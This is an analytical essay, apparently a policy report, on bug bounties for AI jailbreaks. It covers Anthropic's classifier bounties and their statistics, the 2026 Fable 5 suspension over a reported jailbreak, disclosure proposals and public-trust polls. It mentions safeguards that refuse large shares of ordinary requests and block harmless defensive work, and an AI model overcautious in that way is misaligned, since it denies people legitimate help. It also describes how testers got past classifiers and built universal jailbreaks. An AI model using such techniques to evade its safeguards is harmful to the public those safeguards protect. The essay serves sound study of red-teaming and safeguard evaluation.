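They would also like an independent expert to hear appeals against a lab's grading. The lab's leaders would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and published statistics would show how often they did. An appeal would share the confidential details with only one more person, who would be vetted. Longpre and colleagues describe an independent panel that settled disputes in an AI testing contest at DEF CON in 2024, so the idea is practical. It would be harder to find judges who understand both biological weapons and jailbreaks and don't work for a lab.

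Publishing aggregate statistics on jailbreaks would carry very little risk, but the statistics could easily mislead. Suppose that in one year 200 people test one lab's model and find ten jailbreaks, while ten people test another lab's model and find two. The first lab has more jailbreaks in total but fewer per tester, with one for every 20 people compared with one for every five. Labs would therefore also need to publish how many people took part, how long they spent and what was in scope. Publishing repair times could help attackers guess how long a method will keep working, but a delay of a few months would remove most of that advantage.

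The most ambitious proposal from Barton-Cooper and Gleave is a clearing house modelled on the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has received reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. The AI version would vet researchers, grade their jailbreaks on a common scale, and notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researchers publish, pay them from a fund provided by the labs, and release figures on each model.

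A clearing house would prevent any one company from suppressing a finding, and it would solve the problem of jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. But it would also hold details of many dangerous flaws in one place, and Longpre and colleagues warn that such collections could attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by storing nothing. A clearing house would have to accept some of the risk, because it couldn't publish statistics without keeping records.

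Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of five labs had an independent 2% chance (another invented figure) of leaking a jailbreak before the repair, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. Telling all five could still be better than telling one and leaving the other four open to an attack they don't know about.

If the labs funded the clearing house, it would depend on the companies it graded, as auditors do. Part of the system already exists. FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, and staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI advised on its design. But labs don't have to engage with it. Those with the worst records would have the most to lose from published figures and might not join a voluntary clearing house, which would then mainly cover labs that need less scrutiny.

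## What an unclaimed bounty proves

Labs sometimes report that nobody claimed a bounty's top reward. How reassuring this is depends on who tried, how long they spent and what they had to do to win. Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case. Anthropic trains these safety classifiers on examples written by an AI model following a list of rules (the "constitution") about what to allow. The company has published results for six tests, and somebody won in three of them.

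### Anthropic's first two tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a private bounty on HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons. A single method that worked on all ten would earn $15,000.

Nobody found a qualifying flaw. Anthropic usually describes the effort as over 3,000 hours, which is cautious because the researchers' best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

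The testers submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. By that standard, nine reports had answers to more than six of the ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five.

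One report did seem to have beaten all ten questions, but it depended on a software fault that let testers see a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count it because the classifier had worked. That makes sense in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed, so anyone asking whether the whole system was secure should probably count it.

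The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of robustness unless the refusal rate is also reported, because a system that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. Anthropic then developed classifiers that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and stopped more than 95% of a large set of automated attacks.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its classifiers. The challenge probably used the newer classifiers, since it was about chemical weapons, the subject they covered. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in a week. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

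HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. The four teams shared $55,000.

The rules had changed along with the classifiers. Anyone could enter the public challenge, which had eight questions instead of ten. An automatic grader gave entrants an immediate verdict, whereas testers in the private bounty could usually resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them in response to a real attack.

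The grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. This error rate is small, but a single wrong grade can matter when the headline result is one universal jailbreak or none. Anthropic regraded the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

### The later rounds

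In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4. The announcement gives no results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty results for four systems. The first guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its results probably include the May 2025 round. Testers had eight CBRN questions for each system, and the top reward rose to $35,000 for the last two.

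| System | Attack queries | Methods that got at least six questions answered | Methods that got all eight answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4, with one classifier that reads answers alongside prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4, with a two-stage system in which a cheap classifier refers suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
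| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cheap check on the model's internal activity before the classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote.

The researchers know of no universal jailbreak of the Sonnet 4.5 system, which testers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. The system was also much more practical to use than the 2024 prototype, flagging only 0.05% of real traffic. But the result is null only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues define it as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions, and one tester's method got at least six of the eight answered.

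### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 hours without a find, the upper bound on the rate is one find per 1,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, the figure Anthropic cited when it launched Claude Fable 5, the bound is one per 333 hours. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate as high as the bound. At one find per 333 hours, five people working full-time for a year, or about 10,000 hours in total, would find 30 universal jailbreaks on average.

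A single find may be enough to do serious damage, because other people can copy it. For a lab to be 95% confident that 10,000 hours of attack would have less than a 10% chance of producing one, the same formula requires its testers to spend about 284,000 hours without a find. That is 60 times the estimated effort in Anthropic's first bounty.

Null results of a realistic size can therefore support the claim that universal jailbreaks take a lot of work to find, but not that none exist. The labs mostly make the first claim. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it wants attackers to need considerable time and effort to find them.

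The formula also helps in comparing rounds. Testers found universal jailbreaks in the public challenge but none in the private bounty on Anthropic's 2024 prototype, which is only weak evidence that the prototype was stronger. If testers had found universal jailbreaks in both systems at the challenge's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the private bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The prototype probably was stronger, but the best reason to think so is that it refused nearly half of all requests.

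The later rounds are similar. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system and none in 198,000 queries against the Sonnet 4.5 system. If the Sonnet 4.5 system had been just as weak, there would still have been a 32% chance of finding none. The less complete jailbreaks are slightly better evidence of progress. At the old rate, there would have been about a 12% chance of finding no more than one jailbreak that got at least six answers.

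The two-stage system had by far the stronger null result. If it had been as weak as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system, there would have been only about a 4% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks in 569,000 queries. It may well have been a real improvement, but it is also the system that the experts outside the bounty broke.

### Why the arithmetic is too simple

The formula assumes that every hour of testing is equally likely to find a flaw. In the public challenge, this was clearly false. If participants spread their time evenly, they had spent about 2,640 hours by the end of the fifth day, and nobody had passed all eight levels. The formula then gave an upper bound of one success per 880 hours. Even at that rate, the last two days should have produced about one success, but they produced four. People learn about a system as they attack it, so results from the early hours don't reliably predict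 later ones.

For the same reason, adding up hours spent by different people is misleading. Active testers in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, and participants in the public challenge spent about 11. Cunningham and colleagues report that the four universal jailbreaks of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system took an average of 27 hours each to find, and the one against Claude Opus 4 took 100. If everyone stops after 26 hours, a large group could miss a flaw that one persistent person would have found.

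The formula also treats all testers as equally skilled. If only 5% of 3,000 hours came from people capable of finding a universal jailbreak, the test contained 150 useful hours, and the upper bound for those people is one find per 50 hours. An attacker who hired them for 1,000 hours might get up to 20 universal jailbreaks, whereas the original calculation gave an upper bound of one.

Finally, real attackers may not resemble the testers. They are worse off in some ways, because they have no grader to help them and may lose their accounts if they keep triggering the classifiers. But they have no deadline and don't need the lab's approval. They can also automate the search. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few attackers could afford that much, but those who automate could still do a lot of testing that a count of human hours would miss.

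Even a good null result applies only to the model version that people attacked. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at refusing dangerous biology requests when it relied on its training alone. The classifiers might make up for this, but a null result for GPT-5.5 couldn't establish that they do.

### How the terms affect a null result

People will only put as much effort into winning a reward as they think it justifies. If a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find on average, a $15,000 reward works out at $15 an hour and a $50,000 reward at $50, before allowing for the risk that somebody else wins first. A specialist who can earn $100 an hour elsewhere has no financial reason to try for the $50,000 unless they expect to succeed within 500 hours. If the reward goes unclaimed, outsiders learn very little about whether that specialist could find a jailbreak in 5,000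 hours.

This limits Schechter's idea that an unclaimed reward sets a minimum on the cost of breaking a system. At best, the minimum is about the size of the reward, and $50,000 is not much money for a government or a well-funded terrorist group. Money also isn't everyone's motive. People attacked the system in Anthropic's public challenge during its first two days, when there was no prize.

The effect of vetting is harder to judge. Sharma and colleagues say that Anthropic chose participants for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. This probably raised the average level of skill, but vetting also excludes talented people the lab doesn't know, and an NDA puts off some who would pass. A lab could find out which effect is larger by running an open round and a private round against the same system.

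Other things being equal, an unclaimed five-question bounty is better evidence of strong safeguards than an unclaimed ten-question one, because the five-question test is easier to pass. For example, a jailbreak with an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, has a 33% chance of beating all five questions but only an 11% chance of beating all ten.

Questions also vary a lot in difficulty. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports contained an acceptable answer to the easiest question, and only four contained one to the hardest. A lab could make a null result much more likely by including one question that its classifiers guard especially well. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. This is sensible, but outsiders can't check whether a lab has done it if the questions are secret.

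There is a good argument for requiring one method that works on everything. Someone without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable help with many steps, and couldn't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has only a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps.

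But an attacker who fails with one method can try another, as two of the four winners of the public challenge did. Anthropic allowed for this in its first bounty by combining everything each tester had submitted. The best tester still got only six of the ten questions answered at the stricter standard of detail. OpenAI's current bounty requires a single prompt, so the full reward could go unclaimed even if a tester got every question answered by using a different prompt for each.

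### OpenAI's missing results

OpenAI has run bio bounties for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and does not appear to have published the outcome of any of them. It announced the first two in *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), but has added no results to either page. Outsiders don't know whether the rewards went unclaimed, how many people took part, how long they spent or how many questions they got the models to answer.

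OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that someone won the bounty. A lab whose safeguards had held would want to say so, as Anthropic did, but OpenAI may keep all its bounty results private.

OpenAI's decision to double the reward in July 2026 is no easier to interpret. The company might have raised it to make people try harder because nobody had won, or because somebody had won and it thought the finding was worth more than $25,000. It might simply have been more worried about what its newer models could do. The programme is now permanent, so it has no closing date on which anyone would expect the company to announce a result.

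### What other testers have found

Outside testers have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's recent models, though the published cases mostly involve cyberattacks rather than biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, the day applications opened for the GPT-5.5 bio bounty. It describes a universal jailbreak that took experts at the UK's AI Security Institute six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

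The biological safeguards did better. Expert testers got the model itself to give answers it should have refused, but a classifier caught the most important jailbreaks. By launch, the full system blocked every serious jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified.

GPT-5.6 was no harder for the institute to break. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

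Six hours is far less than the 1,000 or more that a null result can suggest, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, see the exact wording of its policies and watch the classifiers' verdicts as it tested GPT-5.6. Someone with ordinary access would probably need much longer. Still, the institute's success is a good reason not to assume that a long search by bounty hunters shows the best that anyone could do.

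*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safety filters of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with a success rate as high as 88%. This is alarming, but getting some information about biological weapons out of a chatbot is easier than winning a bounty, which requires detailed answers to a set of questions.

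Some dangerous requests may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by SecureBio in which the model, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2%. The answers the model gave may not all have been dangerous, but an unclaimed reward for a universal jailbreak doesn't show how often a model answers requests it should refuse when no jailbreak is used.

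OpenAI also hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. This null result is more impressive than any most bounties could produce, because the firms had experience with OpenAI's earlier models and could see which safeguard had blocked them. But OpenAI's own automated searches, which had even deeper access, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks.

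## Whether bounty results change anyone's trust

A bounty result can change people's trust in a company only if they hear about it and give it some weight. The clearest real-world test so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic released a powerful new model and cited a bounty as evidence that its safeguards were robust. Three days later, the US government imposed restrictions that took the model off the market.

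### The launch of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access to Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anyone could use Fable 5, but when its safety classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

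Anthropic announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could catch attackers before they did much damage.

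The institute's progress might have worried a careful reader more than the bounty reassured them, since the institute had needed only six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that spring. But "no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours" is easier to remember and repeat than a caveat about an unfinished test.

The first public challenge came within days, when a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which left the separate classifiers intact. It also said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

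Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders couldn't easily check. They could judge from the screenshots how dangerous the answers looked, but they had to rely on Anthropic, whose safeguards were in question, to find out which model had written them.

### The suspension

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way to get information that could be used in a cyberattack, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models.

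Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. It isn't clear who started this. According to one account, the government asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

On 12 June, officials told Anthropic to withdraw both models. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and received no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone.

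Anthropic's bounty seems to have had no influence on the officials who made this decision. Amazon's warning influenced them a lot, and there was good reason to take it seriously, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose money if officials overreacted. People tend to believe a warning that goes against the interests of whoever gives it. A company that announces a bounty result for a model it is selling benefits if people believe the result, which gives them less reason to trust it.

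### What each side made of Amazon's finding

Anthropic called the finding a "narrow potential jailbreak" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

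Later tests supported Anthropic's factual claims. Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

The government's complaint was largely about how Anthropic had responded. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to White House adviser David Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and officials then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that none of this would have happened if it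 had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

An administration official also told Axios that other models didn't pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. This suggests an answer to Anthropic's point about weaker models. A method that gets past a very capable model's safeguards may extract only something trivial at first, but it might later extract something no weaker model could provide. Anthropic replies that Amazon's method couldn't do this. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, and in its view Amazon had only got harmless requests through.

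Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who coined the phrase "bug bounty Botox", sided with Anthropic. The company had privately shown her Amazon's report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic doesn't pay her, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the researchers had made the kind of requests that defenders make every day, and that blocking these would make the model worse at defence.

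Moussouris was partly right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. After the model returned, she still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop. Moussouris noted that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so they can't have been persuaded by its details. They seem to have thought losing such a useful tool would do more harm than anything the report might contain. Moussouris based her defence of the model on her own reading of the report, and didn't cite Anthropic's bounty either.

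### A poor test in one respect

The government already distrusted Anthropic before Fable 5 came out, so officials would have been hard to persuade with any bounty result. The two sides had been fighting over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also describe a dispute about who could use an earlier version of Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

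Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that fear of Chinese access was among the government's motives for the limits. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though their evidence was unclear. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this with it. US senator Mark Warner suggested another motive, the administration's open hostility towards Anthropic.

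Because there were so many other reasons for the decision, we can't tell from this episode how much a bounty result would reassure a government that had no quarrel with the company. But the result wasn't enough to protect Anthropic when a credible outsider reported a problem.

### Whether the bounty helped to restore access

The bounty had looked for universal jailbreaks, and Amazon's report didn't describe one, so both results could be correct. The bounty gave officials no reason to dismiss Amazon's report. Even if no one had found a universal jailbreak in 10,000 hours, officials would have learned little about how many narrow ones existed.

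Anthropic soon stopped relying on the bounty. On 12 June, it cited "thousands of hours" of testing by the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff, without mentioning the bounty separately. It repeated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but left out the institute's progress towards one.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff for joint research, and computing power for testing.

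CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports a letter to Anthropic in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. He did not credit the bounty, and Anthropic didn't mention the bounty's result in its own account of the restoration.

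The bounty result may have helped in private, since Anthropic's staff spent days in talks with officials and could have raised it. But once CAISI had tested the safeguards itself, officials had little need to rely on bounty hunters they had never met. If the bounty did help, it more likely did so by giving Anthropic a chance to find weaknesses before launch, which could have made CAISI's verdict more favourable.

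Anthropic launched another programme on HackerOne alongside the restoration, the unpaid one for reporting cyber jailbreaks. It was a promise to listen to outsiders in future, which came closer to addressing officials' complaints than a record of past testing would have.

Andrew Bolster of the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders had become wary of relying on AI services that could disappear from the global market, and that bringing Fable 5 back might not restore their trust. Even if the bounty convinced customers that the model was safe, they might still not want to depend on it.

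Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage labs from being transparent with the government about their models. A lab that had watched a competitor lose its main product over a narrow jailbreak would have more reason to keep its own bounty findings quiet. Critics of the labs might instead conclude that such findings should be less secret, since officials learned about this jailbreak from a company that was free to tell them, while a participant in Anthropic's private biological bounty would have needed Anthropic's permission to do so.

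### A rival programme's count

On 16 June, while Fable 5 was offline, 0DIN, a competing bounty programme, published its own figures. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks of many companies' models and runs its catalogue of them against each new model on release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of these existing jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. By the same count, 130 had worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8.

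0DIN has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, which the post advertises. Hall also attributes the suspension to Pliny's viral jailbreak, but Anthropic and the reporters who reconstructed the events traced it to Amazon's report.

Even so, the figures are more flattering than embarrassing for Anthropic. The number of working jailbreaks fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, though 0DIN had less time with Fable 5 and expected to find more. Someone checking whether the safeguards are improving could learn more from this series than from Anthropic's single result, because 0DIN used a similar test each time and published a number above zero.

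The 11 jailbreaks don't contradict Anthropic's bounty result either. 0DIN didn't claim any were universal, and it published neither their severity nor what they made the model do. Some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request. Hall doesn't say whether 0DIN checked for this.

The two announcements show how hard it is for an ordinary reader to decide whom to trust. One programme reports no jailbreaks and the other reports 11. Both results may be correct, but the organisers of each programme have a commercial interest.

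### What the public thinks

Most people probably never heard about the bounty. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, during the suspension. Only 51% had heard of Claude, and 9% of those who knew of any AI tool had used Claude in the past month. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. If most Americans had no view about a model the government had just forced off the market, very few can have been influenced by a line about bounty testing in its launch announcement.

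The poll measured which of two organisations people trusted more, so it can't show how much they trusted either. It also came after the suspension and had no earlier round for comparison, so Anthropic's 14% might have been lower without the bounty or higher without Amazon's report.

In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of respondents supported making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review before release. These figures are probably a little high, because respondents had to choose between support and opposition. When asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, respondents could say they were unsure, and 33% did. Another 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

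A bounty whose results stay private offers neither the publication nor the independent review that these respondents supported. People may also be suspicious because the company itself proposed how outsiders should check it. But nobody asked the respondents about bounties, and they might have regarded one as a kind of independent review.

Other surveys also find little trust in AI or the companies building it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that trust in AI remained low. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

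Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred assessments by independent experts to companies' assessments of themselves, and even to direct government testing. Verasight's question seems slightly unfair to both sides because it offered no independent option. Some of the 30% who chose the government might have preferred an outside expert.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the research organisation RAND that offered more choices. In March and April 2025, the survey asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most popular single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose some form of management, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. The question concerns who should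 run AI, so it bears only indirectly on testing, but people seem more comfortable when no single organisation is in charge, whereas in a private bounty the lab controls nearly everything.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether the Fable 5 episode changed public attitudes. The centre interviewed 1,241 Americans in February and March and again between 16 June and 19 July, which covered most of the suspension and the first weeks after it. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, and the share who expected AI to affect the country badly fell from 41.9% to 39.5%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

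The survey could detect changes in opinion, because opposition to new data centres nearby rose by almost 12 percentage points over the same period. Attitudes to AI in general therefore seem to have stayed fairly steady during a widely reported dispute about an AI model's safety. But the centre didn't ask about trust in AI companies, which could have changed without affecting these answers. If even the suspension made little difference, a bounty result is unlikely to change public opinion much.

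### What experiments have found

Polls measure what people think, but they can't easily show why. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning people to groups, giving each group different information, and comparing their answers. If the groups are large enough, the information is the only likely reason for a difference in the answers.

The closest experiment concerned AI audits rather than bounties. In a survey of 3,002 people, some received information about audits, and participants also judged invented companies whose features varied at random (a conjoint design). Participants favoured companies that carried out audits, but gave them less credit for self-audits than for audits by an outsider.

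A bounty resembles both an external audit and a self-audit, since outsiders do the testing but the company sets the terms. If the public sees it as outside scrutiny, a lab might gain nearly as much trust as it would from an external audit, for far less money and with far less access. If people focus on who controls it, they may see it as a self-audit. The experiment didn't include bounties, so it doesn't show which is more likely. A separate conjoint experiment in seven countries suggests that control matters to people, since they generally preferred public oversight of AI to self-regulation by companies.

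Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, tested which characteristics of a company make people trust it. In February 2024, they recruited 600 people in Singapore, mostly through Telegram groups. Each person graded 40 short descriptions of imaginary AI companies. The descriptions covered five characteristics, each with three versions, for 243 possible combinations. The researchers treated each person's first 13 grades as practice and analysed the other 27, leaving 16,200 grades in total.

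A company with the worst version of everything would get a grade of about 2.9. The table shows how much each better version added.

| Characteristic | Worst version | Middle version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how its technology works | No explanation | Selective explanation: +0.87 | Full explanation: +1.82 |
| Attention to society and customers | Neither sees the benefits for society nor uses feedback | Sees the benefits: +0.69 | Sees the benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
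| Standards it follows | Its own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | Small public dataset | Large public dataset: +0.43 | Small purpose-built dataset: +0.02 |
| Where its technology works | Standard conditions | Some complex conditions: +0.12 | Many complex conditions: +0.14 |

Using customers' feedback added about 0.8 points by itself (the difference between the middle and best versions in the second row). This is the closest thing in the study to a bounty, which also lets a company learn from outsiders. Companies that both used feedback and gave full explanations gained more than the two effects added together. The same might be true of a bounty whose results the lab publishes, though a customer's suggestion is quite different from a hacker's report of a dangerous flaw.

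The vignettes didn't say whether an ordinary person could understand the explanations, but participants still gave companies a good deal of credit for providing them. Prissé and colleagues conclude that simply explaining the technology in public seems to inspire confidence. If so, a lab might gain trust by publishing a long report that few readers can follow, whether or not its safeguards are any good.

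Participants also had no reason to doubt what they read, because the researchers told them that a company used feedback. In real life, the company would usually make that claim itself. An announcement from a real lab would probably have a smaller effect, especially on someone who already distrusts AI companies.

In the working paper *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at how people react when a check finds mistakes. They surveyed 2,000 Americans about post-election audits. One group read only that the Democrat had won a presidential election. Another also read that an audit had confirmed the result. Two more groups read that the audit had confirmed the result but changed the total vote count, by 0.02% for one group and 1% for the other.

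Jaffe and colleagues found that audits revealing a typical number of errors raised voters' confidence only slightly, if at all. Who carried out the audit and how officials announced the results mattered more than the number of errors, unless the errors were exceptionally large.

If people react to bounties as they do to election audits, labs may have less to fear from publishing a few jailbreaks than they think, and using an independent organiser could do more for public trust than finding no flaws. But an audit that finds a few miscounted votes can still confirm that the right candidate won. Finding a jailbreak is less reassuring, because one serious flaw may be enough to cause harm.

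### An experiment on bounties

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of a bounty on trust. Research on bounties has mostly measured what companies get from them. Wang and colleagues, for example, studied the bug reports that Google's higher rewards brought in, but didn't ask whether Google's users trusted the company more.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly divide a large sample of adults into seven groups and describe an invented lab's new model to each group.

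| Group | What participants read about testing |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | The lab has opened a bounty |
| C | The lab's own staff found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours |
| D | Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours |
| E | The same as D, plus the fact that the lab chose the testers, graded their work and didn't count narrow jailbreaks |
| F | Bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, and the lab repaired and published all of them |
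| G | An independent auditor found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours |

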